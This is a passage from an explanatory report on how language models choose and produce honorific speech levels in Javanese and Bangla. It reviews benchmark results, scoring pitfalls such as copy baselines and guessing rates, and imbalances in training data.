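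The comparison with GPT-4o isn't quite fair, because DistilBERT had thousands of labelled examples from the same books, while GPT-4o had none and apparently had to label the whole collection. But the small models' success shows that the written forms carry enough information to identify the level, even without knowing who is speaking. Ambiguous sentences therefore can't explain GPT-4o's low score. A deployer can also use a small model as a cheap automatic grader, at least for text that resembles the dictionary.

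### Changing the level of a sentence

Grading a rewritten sentence is harder than grading a label, because there may be several good answers. Farhansyah and colleagues used BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that measures how much of the output also appears in a reference answer. It counts matching single words and matching runs of two, three and four words. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of the output's runs of each length that match, then

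BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

where *b* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is lower.

BLEU has a serious weakness for this purpose, which one of the Srini sentences shows. Suppose the task is to turn the ngoko alus sentence *Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambenge pincuk* into krama alus, and a lazy program returns it unchanged. The reference differs only in having *ambengipun* for *ambenge*. Five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four. Multiplying 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3 gives 1/12, and the fourth root of 1/12 is about 0.54. The program scores 54 out of 100 for doing nothing, and its sentence still addresses the listener as an intimate. (BLEU properly pools the counts over a whole test set, so the score for one sentence is only an illustration.)

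The remedy is to compare the model with a copy baseline, the score each sentence would get if left unchanged. Farhansyah and colleagues computed this baseline, and a model shows some skill at changing levels only if it scores higher. The table lists GPT-4o's score first, with the copy baseline in brackets.

| From | To ngoko | To ngoko alus | To krama | To krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | – | 23.7 (30.3) | 22.9 (10.1) | 19.7 (8.2) |
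| Ngoko alus | 38.8 (30.0) | – | 16.8 (8.7) | 35.0 (28.1) |
| Krama | 36.8 (10.0) | 17.7 (8.7) | – | 32.6 (31.5) |
| Krama alus | 29.9 (8.2) | 24.3 (28.1) | 25.6 (31.4) | – |

GPT-4o's output was closer to the reference than the unchanged original sentence in nine of the twelve directions. The original was closer when the task was to turn ngoko into ngoko alus, or krama alus into either of the middle levels. The results were split the same way on a second measure, chrF++, which also compares runs of letters and so gives credit for partly matching words.

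The table also suggests that GPT-4o was better at making Javanese casual than at making it polite. It beat the copy baseline by about 27 points going from krama to ngoko, but by only 13 going from ngoko to krama. The gain was 22 points from krama alus to ngoko and 11 in the other direction. The baselines are nearly the same in both directions, so the gains can reasonably be compared. Although GPT-4o overrated politeness when reading, it was weaker at making text more polite, which matters more for avoiding insults.

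Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than simply copying the input in only four directions. The five smaller models scored below 1.3 in every direction, far below what copying would have scored. Some answered in the wrong language. When asked to put a polite announcement into krama alus, Llama produced an Indonesian sentence about greeting friends. Scores this low don't measure politeness, so it helps to read a few dozen outputs before calculating anything.

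BLEU can score a translation too low as well as too high. *Menapa* and *punapa* are two forms of the same krama word for "what", but a model that writes one where the reference has the other loses marks. A deployer would learn more from a list of the places where the two levels differ and a count of how many the model changed correctly, though someone who knows the levels has to prepare the list. The remark about nice-smelling hair has five such places between ngoko and krama alus, and GPT-4o changed two of them correctly, if *punapa* is accepted.

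### Translating to and from Indonesian

The third task was translation between Indonesian and Javanese, in both directions. The figures are GPT-4o's BLEU scores.

| Javanese level | From Javanese into Indonesian | From Indonesian into Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 38.3 | 27.8 |
| Ngoko alus | 30.6 | 14.5 |
| Krama | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Krama alus | 27.5 | 15.6 |

BLEU scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern within each column is informative. GPT-4o scored only 5 points lower when translating krama into Indonesian than when translating ngoko. When translating into krama, it scored roughly half of what it did for ngoko. This gap could easily mislead a deployer, because a model that understands an elder's krama message well seems able to reply in krama too.

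The smaller models again made more basic errors. The Gemma-based SahabatAI translated *jeruk* ("orange") as *jambu* ("guava"), which would be wrong at any level of respect. The word is *jeruk* in both Indonesian and ngoko.

### Choosing a level for two speakers

The first three tasks supply the level or ask only for its name. The fourth is closest to ordinary use, because the model has to work out the level from the speakers' relationship. Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios, each with two roles, a situation and a statement of who has the higher standing. In one, a grandchild hands a grandmother her glasses; the grandchild should use krama alus and the grandmother ngoko. In another, a teacher asks a student what he has eaten; the teacher should use ngoko and the student krama. The prompt included one sample conversation to show the format. The fine-tuned DistilBERT then labelled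 each line the model wrote, and the line counted as correct if the label matched the expected level.

For the first speaker, six of the seven models scored between 40 and 47 percent, and Sailor2 scored 48.8 percent. For the second speaker, all seven scored between 55 and 60 percent. These mediocre scores look worse when compared with how often each level was the right answer.

| Expected level | First speaker | Second speaker |
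|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 69 | 97 |
| Ngoko alus | 9 | 11 |
| Krama | 8 | 15 |
| Krama alus | 74 | 37 |
| Total | 160 | 160 |

A program that ignored the scenario and always wrote ngoko would be right for 69 of the 160 first speakers (43.1 percent) and 97 of the 160 second speakers (60.6 percent). GPT-4o did no better. It scored 43.1 percent for first speakers and 60.0 percent for second speakers, which correspond to 69 and 96 correct lines.

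GPT-4o therefore did not measurably outperform a program that never reads the roles and situation in the prompt. No other model did better for the second speaker than a program that always writes ngoko, either. For the first speaker, krama alus was the most common right answer, so always writing it would have scored 46.3 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched that score, and only Sailor2 exceeded it, by four lines.

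GPT-4o may still have used levels other than ngoko, since two systems can reach the same total by getting different lines right. Farhansyah and colleagues report that the models wrote mostly ngoko, but their samples include some correct switches. In one of Gemini's dialogues, a grandfather tells his grandchild in ngoko to study hard, and the grandchild replies in krama, *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau* ("Yes, Grandfather. I'll study hard"). A model could get many such cases right and get as many others wrong, for example by using krama between friends.

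The grader, DistilBERT, may also have mislabelled some lines. It was trained on clean dictionary sentences, but all seven models mixed Indonesian words into their dialogues. In one of Gemma's dialogues, a stranger asked for directions answers *Maaf Pak, aku kurang tau kok. Aku baru di sini* ("Sorry, sir, I don't really know. I'm new here"), which is colloquial Indonesian. DistilBERT can't answer "none of these", so it had to give that line one of the four Javanese levels. Farhansyah and colleagues report no check of its labels against human judgement for such text. Even at the accuracy it achieved on the dictionary sentences, it would mislabel about seven lines in every 160, and it probably did worse on mixed text.

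Chance adds further uncertainty. With 160 scenarios, a score of 43 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Each model also produced only one set of dialogues, at a setting that makes its output vary from run to run. Sailor2's nine-line lead over GPT-4o is well within the margin of error and is no reason to choose Sailor2. The comparison with the always-ngoko program is less affected by this uncertainty, because no model scored clearly above the program, and a real grasp of the relationships should have produced a large gap.

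The higher scores for the second speaker are also misleading, because ngoko was the right answer more often for that speaker. The models did better for the second speaker only in ngoko, and worse at the other three levels. A chat assistant is nearly always in the second speaker's position, replying to someone else's opening.

Farhansyah and colleagues also ran the dialogues with a short list of hints in the prompt explaining when to use each level. Of the fourteen scores (seven models, two speakers each), four rose, four stayed the same and six fell. Llama improved most, from 55 to 60 percent for the second speaker. This matched GPT-4o but did not beat the program that always writes ngoko. The hints covered the right distinctions, so pasting a summary of Javanese etiquette into a prompt may not fix anything.

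A team repeating this task can avoid most of these problems with little extra work. If each level is the right answer equally often, a program that always writes the same level will score only 25 percent and won't look competent. Each level also needs enough cases. With only eight krama scenarios for the first speaker, one line changes that level's score by more than 12 points. Two people who know the levels well should label perhaps a hundred of the model's own lines by hand to check how often the automatic grader agrees with them. This check matters even more if the grader is itself a language model. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants, graders of this kind confused neighbouring politeness forms, and their agreement with human graders rose from 0.69 to 0.94 only after the researchers added a simple check of the word endings.

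Reviewers should also be able to accept more than one level. The scenarios allow only one right answer per line, so some lines counted as errors, such as those using the mix of levels many younger Javanese use with their parents, might not bother anyone.

### Understanding questions in krama

In LORAXBENCH, Aji and Cohn give a model the same questions in a casual and a formal register, so any difference in the scores should come from the register and not from the difficulty of the questions. The six tasks include answering questions about a passage, choosing the more likely cause of an event and translating into Indonesian. They tested 21 models in Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese.

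Aji and Cohn describe the drop in performance from ngoko to krama as consistent across all models and tasks. Their figures show a clear tendency, though a slightly less uniform one. In the language inference task, where a model decides whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither, 18 of the 21 models did better in ngoko, two did equally well in both, and one did very slightly better in krama. In Sundanese, the pattern for the same task was reversed, with 17 models doing better in the formal register.

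The table gives results for three of the models. Inference scores are percentages of correct answers, and translation scores are chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100. In each cell, the casual register comes first and the formal one second.

| Model and task | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, inference | 64.7 / 54.2 | 63.6 / 66.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 |
| SahabatAI, inference | 72.6 / 70.1 | 71.2 / 73.8 | 53.5 / 51.5 |
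| Gemini 2.5 Flash, inference | 83.1 / 81.3 | 82.1 / 82.4 | 70.9 / 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, translation | 60.4 / 54.1 | 60.5 / 65.5 | 51.5 / 52.5 |
| SahabatAI, translation | 80.4 / 77.8 | 75.4 / 83.2 | 63.4 / 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, translation | 85.5 / 86.0 | 78.6 / 88.2 | 75.9 / 81.9 |

In Madurese, most models did better with the casual register in inference but with the formal one in translation. Aji and Cohn suggest that formal Sundanese and Madurese are more common in everyday use and online than krama is, so models have had more chance to learn them. Deployers can't assume that a result for Javanese also holds for neighbouring languages.

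The agreement among so many models is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't all answered the same questions. Different groups of translators produced the ngoko and krama versions, and if the krama group made some questions harder to follow, every model would have scored lower in krama. But the size of the gap seems to depend on the model. On Javanese inference, Qwen scored more than 10 points lower in krama than in ngoko, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest of the three, scored less than 2 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored slightly higher in krama on three of the six Javanese tasks. Stronger models may have largely overcome the difficulty of reading krama.

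That would be good news for elderly users, who could write to an assistant politely without getting worse answers. But LORAXBENCH tests only whether a model understands. The model never has to choose a level or write at one, and even the translation task is only into Indonesian. A model could therefore get every question right and still address the user as *kowe*.

### Results for newer models

*Evaluating Machine Translation Models and LLMs for Indonesian–Javanese Translation Across Speech Levels* (Prayoga, Ermawan and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only study from 2026 that scored a language model at separate Javanese levels. The researchers took 1,500 sentences from the Unggah-Ungguh collection, 500 each in ngoko, krama and krama alus. They pasted the Indonesian versions into Google's Gemini chat service in large batches and told it which level to use. They also tested NLLB-200, a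 dedicated translation model that can be set to produce Javanese but not a particular level. The table compares the study's BLEU scores with the earlier ones for the same kind of translation.

| System | Into ngoko | Into krama | Into krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2025 study) | 16.8 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 27.8 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| NLLB-200 (2026 study) | 13.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
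| Gemini chat service (2026 study) | 43.0 | 24.9 | 42.8 |

Gemini's score for krama alus is six times as high as Gemini 1.5 Pro's and is now level with its own score for ngoko. In one test sentence, Bu Dewi (*bu* is a title for an older woman) is picking flowers in front of her house. Gemini's krama alus version, *Bu Dewi mundhut sekar ing ngajeng dalem*, matched the reference word for word. NLLB-200 gave *Dewi mau njupuk kembang ing ngarep omah*, which is entirely in ngoko and drops her title. Both errors would be insulting in a polite note about a neighbour.

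The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two studies used different selections of sentences and different prompts, and the 2026 prompt for krama alus included a brief explanation of when to use that level. Prayoga and colleagues don't say which version of Gemini produced the final translations. The sentences had also been public for about a year, so some of the reference answers may have been in Gemini's training data. No human judged the output, and the study left out ngoko alus, the level that GPT-4o never recognised.

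Plain krama remains the weakest level, at 24.9. Gemini may be using honouring words where the reference has ordinary krama ones, which would fit GPT-4o's tendency to label krama as krama alus. Harmless variants such as *punapa* for *menapa* must account for some of the gap. Reviewers could test the first explanation by reading fifty of the krama translations and noting whether the extra politeness goes to the listener or, more seriously, to the speaker.

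The same study reports that fine-tuning a second translation model, M2M100, raised its overall BLEU score from 3.0 to 32.3. The higher score is unreliable because the test pairs were almost certainly among the training pairs. Prayoga and colleagues say they trained on 3,434 sentence pairs and kept the 1,500 test pairs separate, but 3,434 is exactly the number of ngoko, krama and krama alus sentences in the whole collection. The scores for NLLB-200 before and after fine-tuning are identical to six decimal places, which suggests that the team tested the original model twice.

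Other recent work treats Javanese as though it had no levels. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) gives Javanese a single row in a table of many languages. A translation prompt in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) specifies only "Javanese" and includes examples in ngoko. If the reference answers are also in ngoko, a model that replied in good krama would lose marks for it.

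Developers' announcements don't show whether their models know the Javanese levels. In October 2026 GoTo released a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained for Indonesian and four regional languages, according to The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), a promotional article. GoTo also advertises "deep support" for Javanese in a larger model. No scores by speech level have turned up for either model. GoTo's earlier SahabatAI models, which also had a regional focus, named the level correctly less than half the time.

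There are no published results on the Javanese levels for the strongest models of late 2026. The Gemini figures make it likely that such models can write decent krama alus when a prompt asks for it by name. The only published test of whether models choose it unprompted, for example when addressing a grandmother, used models from 2024. A deployer can test a current model by running each dialogue scenario twice, once with the level named and once with only the roles given. If the model writes good krama in the first run and ngoko in the second, it has the vocabulary but is misjudging the relationship.

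## Testing whether a model fits Bangla address to the relationship

The hard part of Bangla address is choosing between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* for a particular relationship, such as a mother speaking to her son or a nurse to a senior doctor. Many tests of honorifics don't let the model make this choice, so they can't measure how well it chooses.

*KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests Korean partly by telling models to turn polite sentences into casual ones. *UrBLiMP* (2025) covers Urdu, where a plural verb can show respect for a single person, and pairs correct sentences with incorrect ones that have a singular verb. Both are useful checks of grammar, but the question writer has already decided how much respect is due, so the model doesn't have to.

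*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose the form of address. Six lifelong residents of Bangladesh, four Muslim and two Hindu, wrote its 1,719 questions. Of these, 590 test whether the model picks the right pronoun, and 392 test whether it picks the right kinship word or title. Another 345 are puzzles about family relationships, and the remaining 392 are about customs, such as what to do when a guest politely refuses food.

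### One pronoun question, step by step

The pronoun questions follow SPEAKING, the linguist Dell Hymes's checklist for describing any speech situation. The letters stand for setting, participants, ends, act sequence, key, instrumentalities, norms and genre. Sijan and colleagues varied four of these and labelled each question accordingly.

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Setting | Family, office, hospital, academia, general social life |
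| Participants | Older to younger, younger to older, or peers; each combination of genders |
| Ends (the purpose) | Inform, inquire, request, command |
| Key (the tone) | Neutral, informal, polite, angry |

In one question, a mother angrily asks her teenage son how his studies are going. The model receives this in Bangla, without the labels, and must choose the letter for how a mother in urban Bangladesh would conventionally address her son, with A for *apni*, B for *tumi* and C for *tui*.

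*Apni* is for elders, authority figures and strangers, so it doesn't fit the son. A model that simply chose the most polite form would use it anyway. *Tumi* is the usual polite form for someone younger. *Tui* is also possible, since speakers use it with children, and the mother's anger makes it more likely.

In other questions the factors conflict. In one, an elderly deputy director angrily tells her middle-aged assistant about new rules for checking passports. Her age, rank and anger all favour a more familiar pronoun, but the two women are colleagues in a government office, which favours a more formal one.

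Sijan and colleagues describe the cues as implicit. That description fits a question in which a boy leans close to his grandmother and asks why she hasn't told him a story that day. Her age suggests *apni*, and only their closeness suggests *tumi*. Most of the published examples are more explicit, with words like "elderly", "middle-aged" and "politely" in the scenario. Real users seldom describe themselves this explicitly, so a model will probably do worse with them than on the test.

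### Why guessing would score 42.2 percent

Two people labelled each question and could name a second pronoun if it was also acceptable. After senior annotators settled the disagreements, 433 questions had one right answer and 157 had two. When there are two, a model gets the mark for either. This is fairer than the Javanese dialogue test, which allowed only one level per line.

It also makes guessing more rewarding. A random guess among three pronouns is right a third of the time when one is acceptable and two thirds of the time when two are, so the expected score is

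(433 × ⅓ + 157 × ⅔) ÷ 590 = 42.2 percent

A program that always answered *tumi* might do even better. When two pronouns are acceptable, they are probably neighbours on the scale, so one of them is nearly always *tumi*. Anyone using the test should calculate that program's score from the released answers before treating 60 percent as a good result for a model.

Native speakers didn't always agree on the best pronoun. Sijan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For first-choice pronouns, kappa ranged from 0.64 in general social life to 0.79 in hospitals. They revised or dropped questions that stayed contentious, and about 13 percent of the drafts failed quality control. The remaining questions are therefore clearer than many everyday situations.

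### Scores for twelve models

Sijan and colleagues tested six commercial and six downloadable models zero-shot. Scores on address terms ranged from 46.2 percent for Llama 3 8B to 81.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores combine the pronoun questions with the four-option questions on kinship words and titles, so guessing would score about 35 percent, not 42.2.

The combined score hides some large differences. The table gives the percentage of right answers for each of the two parts separately, calculated from the number of pronoun errors that the paper's significance tests imply for each model.

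| Model | All address terms | Pronouns only | Kinship words and titles only | Family puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 83.2 | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.2 | 81.7 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 73.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.0 | 73.1 | 55.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.8 | 72.9 | 52.6 | 48.7 |
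| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.8 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.2 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 61.9 | 76.6 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 66.3 | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 31.9 |
| Random guessing | 35.3 | 42.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did as well on pronouns as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It got one more of the 590 questions right, which is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Llama 3 8B did no better than guessing on kinship words and titles, but somewhat better than guessing on pronouns.

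Sijan and colleagues conclude that performance improves with size, which holds for the Llama and Gemma models. The two Claude models are an exception on pronouns. Sonnet 4 solved twice as many family puzzles as Haiku 3.5 but got only one more pronoun question right. Better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a better sense of how people address each other. A deployer should therefore ask for the pronoun score separately, because the benchmark's overall average gives the family puzzles as much weight as all the address questions together.

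### Too much respect, mostly towards younger people

Most of the models made significantly more over-politeness than under-politeness errors. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B in particular kept choosing *apni* where native speakers preferred *tumi* or *tui*. Under-politeness errors were rare in every model family.

The significance test assumed that, without a bias, errors would split evenly between the two directions. That isn't quite right, because a model can't be too polite when the answer is *apni* or too familiar when it is *tui*. The lean is still convincing, since at least 188 of the questions have a younger person addressing an older one, which gave the models plenty of chances to be too familiar.

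Sijan and colleagues compared the number of errors in each category with the number expected if errors were spread evenly. The speakers' relative age and the setting each made a significant difference for all twelve models. Errors were most common when an older person addressed a younger one and in informal settings, and less common when the speaker was the younger person or the setting was an office or university. The speakers' genders made no significant difference for any model. Tone made a significant difference for two models and purpose for one, but with sixty tests, a few isolated results could easily be due to chance.

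A model with this habit would be safe enough for a junior clerk writing to a director, but it might give an aunt a birthday message that calls her small niece *apni*. Some of the errors in informal settings may be less serious, since the native speakers also agreed least about general social life.

### The opposite lean in Javanese

In Javanese, Farhansyah and colleagues found that models wrote mostly ngoko, even where the relationship called for krama. GPT-4o was included in both the Javanese and Bangla tests, so the results can't be explained simply by the models' general manner, such as a trained habit of courtesy that carries over into every language. The results also rule out a single remedy for both languages, although *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (2026), which introduces the BLADE dataset for correcting Bangla output, describes the problem as shared across languages.

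The most likely cause is the training text. Sijan and colleagues suggest that models see mostly formal Bangla, whereas the public Javanese collections are mostly ngoko. This explanation fits both results but is still a hypothesis.

Some of the contrast could also come from the vocabulary each test requires. Choosing *apni* from a list takes no more vocabulary than choosing *tui*, while writing krama alus takes many special words. A model might therefore lean towards politeness in both languages but have the words for it only in Bangla. GPT-4o overused the "krama alus" label when it only had to name the level, which gives this idea some support.

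A small experiment could separate the explanations by giving a model the Javanese scenarios and a choice of three words for "you" (*kowe*, *sampeyan* and *panjenengan*). If the model picks *panjenengan* for a grandmother but writes to her in ngoko, it lacks the vocabulary for a more polite level. If it picks *kowe*, it has misjudged the relationship.

### Full confidence where two pronouns would do

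A careful writer who is unsure whether to use *tumi* or *tui* might ask. A deployer could hope to make a model do the same by checking its probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text before producing one, so if *tumi* and *tui* had nearly equal probabilities, the product could ask the user.

Sijan and colleagues had access to these probabilities for six of the models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and the two Llama models. They took the log-probability ℓ of each answer letter that appeared among the model's five likeliest outputs, and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

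P(answer) = *e*^ℓ(answer) ÷ (the sum of *e*^ℓ over the available answers)

Suppose *tumi* has a log-probability of −0.1, *tui* has −2.4, and *apni* isn't among the five. Then *tumi* has a probability of about 0.91 and *tui* about 0.09. Sijan and colleagues used two thirds as a rough boundary because an answer above that level is more than twice as probable as any other.

On the 157 questions with two acceptable pronouns, five of the six models gave their preferred pronoun a median probability of 1.00, the same as on questions with only one right answer. The exception was Llama 3 8B, with a median of 0.54. It was also the least accurate model, so its lower median may reflect weaker Bangla more than sensitivity to the ambiguity.

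The question format may explain some of this certainty. Each question asks for the conventional form and allows only one letter, so a model that has learned the annotators' first choice would tend to put most of its probability on that letter. Even so, a deployer can't rely on these probabilities to show when the product should ask the user. Asking the model which of the three pronouns are acceptable, and counting how often it names both correct ones, would be more informative.

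### Muslim kinship terms for Hindu relatives

Bangla speakers use kinship words for neighbours and strangers as well as relatives, and some of these words depend on religion. A father's sister is *fupu* in Muslim families and *pishi* in Hindu ones, and a mother's sister is *khala* or *mashi* respectively. A model can choose the right pronoun and still use a kinship word that assigns the person to the wrong religious community, which is a different error from showing too much or too little respect.

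Sijan and colleagues tested for such swaps by stating a person's religion in some prompts and implying it with a name in others, such as Rahat (Muslim) or Arnab Roy (Hindu). They also repeated the questions without answer options. GPT-4o flagged possible swaps with the help of word lists, and native speakers checked each one.

The models made between 24 and 65 confirmed swaps each. Across all twelve, 439 of the 560 swaps went in the same direction, and the imbalance was significant for every model except Gemma 3 12B. DeepSeek V3.1 had the most lopsided total after Claude Sonnet 4, with 51 swaps one way and 5 the other. According to the paper's main text, the usual mistake was a Muslim word in a Hindu context, such as *fupu* for Arnab Roy's aunt. (The caption above the counts defines the two directions the other way round, but the text and a separate chart agree with each other, so the caption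 is probably wrong.)

The prompts asked for Bangladeshi usage, and about nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim, so the models may have defaulted to the majority's words. Those words would still not suit a Hindu family in Dhaka. In West Bengal, where most people are Hindu, the pattern could be weaker or reversed, but there seems to be no published test of this.

The questions need checking too. One published example asks what Pranab Roy, a Hindu, would call his mother's mother. The options are *thakurma*, *dadi*, *jethi* and *nani*. *Thakurma* is the Hindu word for a father's mother, and the options omit *dida* and *didima*, the usual Hindu words for a mother's mother. A company that reuses these questions should have Hindu and Muslim speakers review them first.

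### Picking the right word and writing it

BanglaSocialBench covers only the standard colloquial Bangla of Bangladesh. Regional varieties such as Sylheti and Chittagonian can have different rules, and a model that followed them would lose marks. The newest models tested date from 2025, and no scores on these questions have turned up for any model released in 2026. The pronoun questions are about how two other people would address each other, so they don't test how a model would address its own user.

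The multiple-choice format is probably the most serious limit, because a model may recognise a word in a list and still not use it. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) measured this gap for kinship words in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The researchers asked five models to write short birthday messages and wedding invitations to relatives such as "my father's elder brother", then gave two of the models four-option questions about the same relatives. GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, picked the right word 91 percent of the time but wrote an accepted one in 36 percent of its messages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 78 and 24 percent.

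Llama's result is partly due to script, because it wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Roman letters, which the scoring program didn't accept. GPT-OSS used the right script throughout, so its gap is better evidence. For instance, when asked to write to a maternal grandmother in Hindi, it used *dadiji*, which means a father's mother.

Two Chinese models from 2026 did better at writing. Kimi-K2.6 produced an accepted word in 49 percent of its messages, and GLM-5.1 in 72 percent. GLM-5.1 also had almost none of the bias towards the father's side of the family that GPT-OSS showed in Hindi. Newer models may be closing the gap, although neither took the four-option test.

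The scoring program may have been too strict in some cases because it looked for the word that names the relationship, which isn't always what people call each other. English speakers don't usually write "Happy birthday, brother-in-law". The accepted Hindi word for a wife's brother, *sala*, is also a common insult, so leaving it out of a birthday message may have been the better choice. In other cases the program may have been too lenient, because it gave credit if the right word appeared anywhere in the answer, even in an explanation.

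*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. One of its questions on social conventions is about how to address a friend's older sister, Anjana, in Malayalam. "Anjana *chechi*" (elder sister Anjana) is polite, the name alone is disrespectful, and *chechi* alone is too impersonal. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model, answered every multiple-choice question on Malayalam social conventions correctly, but was right only 22 percent of the time when it had to judge whether a statement followed from a situation. Those scores rest on about nine questions of each kind, but all five models tested did better on multiple choice in all four languages.

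A written test of Bangla pronouns would be easy to build from the existing scenarios. The model would write what the mother says to her son, and a program would look for both the pronoun and the verb ending, because Bangla speakers often leave the pronoun out. *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026) takes this approach with Japanese, automatically scoring the honorifics in whole emails against the relationship between writer and reader. A chatbot test should run over several turns, because a model that starts with *tumi* and drifts to *apni* would pass a test of single sentences.

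No comparable test of address has turned up for Nepali, Thai, Burmese, Tibetan or Yoruba. *NepPlural* (2026) explains that Nepali builds respect into its grammar, and *BURMESE-SAN* (2026) tests Burmese comprehension, reasoning and writing, but neither scores how well a model fits its address to a relationship. A team working in one of these languages would have to write its own scenarios and could start by varying the same four factors as the Bangla test.

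## Finding why errors reach users and catching them before release

Suppose a wedding hall in Yogyakarta uses an assistant to message its clients, and the assistant has to ask the bride's grandfather, who is hosting the reception, to signal when the drinks should be served. The Unggah-Ungguh collection contains almost exactly this sentence. In krama alus it is *Yen unjukanipun badhe dipunladosaken, panjenengan maringi dhawuh!* In ngoko it is *Yen wedange arep diladekake, ngabanana!* The assistant sends the ngoko version, which addresses the grandfather the way one would order a waiter.

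The error probably reached him for three reasons. The model tended to use ngoko, its instructions didn't identify him, and the tests before release didn't reveal this tendency. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### Training text that is mostly ngoko

Eight of the nine existing Javanese collections that Farhansyah and colleagues examined are mostly ngoko. The table compares them with the team's own Unggah-Ungguh collection. The percentages leave out ngoko alus entries.

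| Collection | Entries | Ngoko (%) | Krama and krama alus (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 44,109 | 96.1 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 105 | 95.2 | 3.8 | 0.31 |
| Dialect identification | 16,498 | 92.1 | 5.7 | 0.50 |
| Javanese Wikipedia | 37,335 | 89.2 | 7.9 | 0.64 |
| Korpus Nusantara, "ngoko" part | 6,059 | 82.6 | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| Speech recognition | 185,076 | 74.8 | 21.3 | 1.06 |
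| Speech synthesis, male | 2,958 | 67.6 | 31.3 | 1.15 |
| Speech synthesis, female | 2,864 | 67.0 | 31.7 | 1.17 |
| Korpus Nusantara, other part | 1,000 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 0.73 |
| Unggah-Ungguh | 4,024 | 35.3 | 50.1 | 1.88 |

The last column is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a collection covers the four levels. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of the levels, then

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

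The result is 0 when every entry is at the same level and 2 when each level has a quarter of the entries. For Wikipedia, the four terms are 0.147 for ngoko, 0.150 for ngoko alus, 0.249 for krama and 0.096 for krama alus, and they add up to 0.64.

Entropy doesn't show which politeness level is most common. The only collection that is mostly krama has an entropy of 0.73, close to Wikipedia's 0.64, but a model would learn opposite habits from the two. Anyone choosing training text should therefore look at the share of each level.

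The nine collections have about 296,000 entries in total. Roughly 80 percent are ngoko and fewer than 2 percent are krama alus. Most of the krama comes from the speech recognition collection, and without that collection the share of ngoko rises to 90 percent. OSCAR is probably closest to what developers of large models use, because it comes from web pages, but the OSCAR sample has only 105 entries, of which 100 are ngoko and none are krama alus.

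These counts are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Farhansyah and colleagues don't say how they labelled the nine collections, but there are so many entries that a program must have labelled most of them. One collection is labelled ngoko in its name, but 17 percent of its entries have another label, so either the collection is mixed or many of the labels are wrong. Errors on that scale wouldn't change the overall pattern, but they would make the figures for the rarest levels unreliable.

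Models may write ngoko because their training text is mostly ngoko, but this is an inference. Farhansyah and colleagues say in their results that the training text may explain the bias and in their conclusion that it is the primary cause, but they never compared models trained on different mixes of levels. The explanation also doesn't account for GPT-4o overusing the krama alus label when naming levels, since krama alus is the rarest level in these text collections.

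An experiment could settle much of this. A team would fine-tune three copies of one small model on the same Javanese content, with 90 percent of it in ngoko for the first copy, 50 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third. The Unggah-Ungguh collection has about 1,400 sentences in both ngoko and krama, which is probably enough for a pilot. Each copy would then write the dialogues, such as those between grandparents and grandchildren or teachers and students.

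If the mix of speech levels in the training text causes the errors, copies of the model trained on more krama should use more of it when addressing grandmothers. They might also use more of it when addressing grandchildren. In that case the model would have learned only which words are common, and balancing the training text would make it too formal with grandchildren instead of too familiar with grandmothers.

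Even less evidence supports the matching explanation for Bangla, that models are trained mostly on formal text, because no count of *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* in Bangla training text has turned up. Counting them in Wikipedia wouldn't help much, because an encyclopedia rarely addresses its readers. For the same reason, the ngoko in Javanese Wikipedia is a plain descriptive style that becomes rude only when a model uses it to address someone owed respect, such as an elder.

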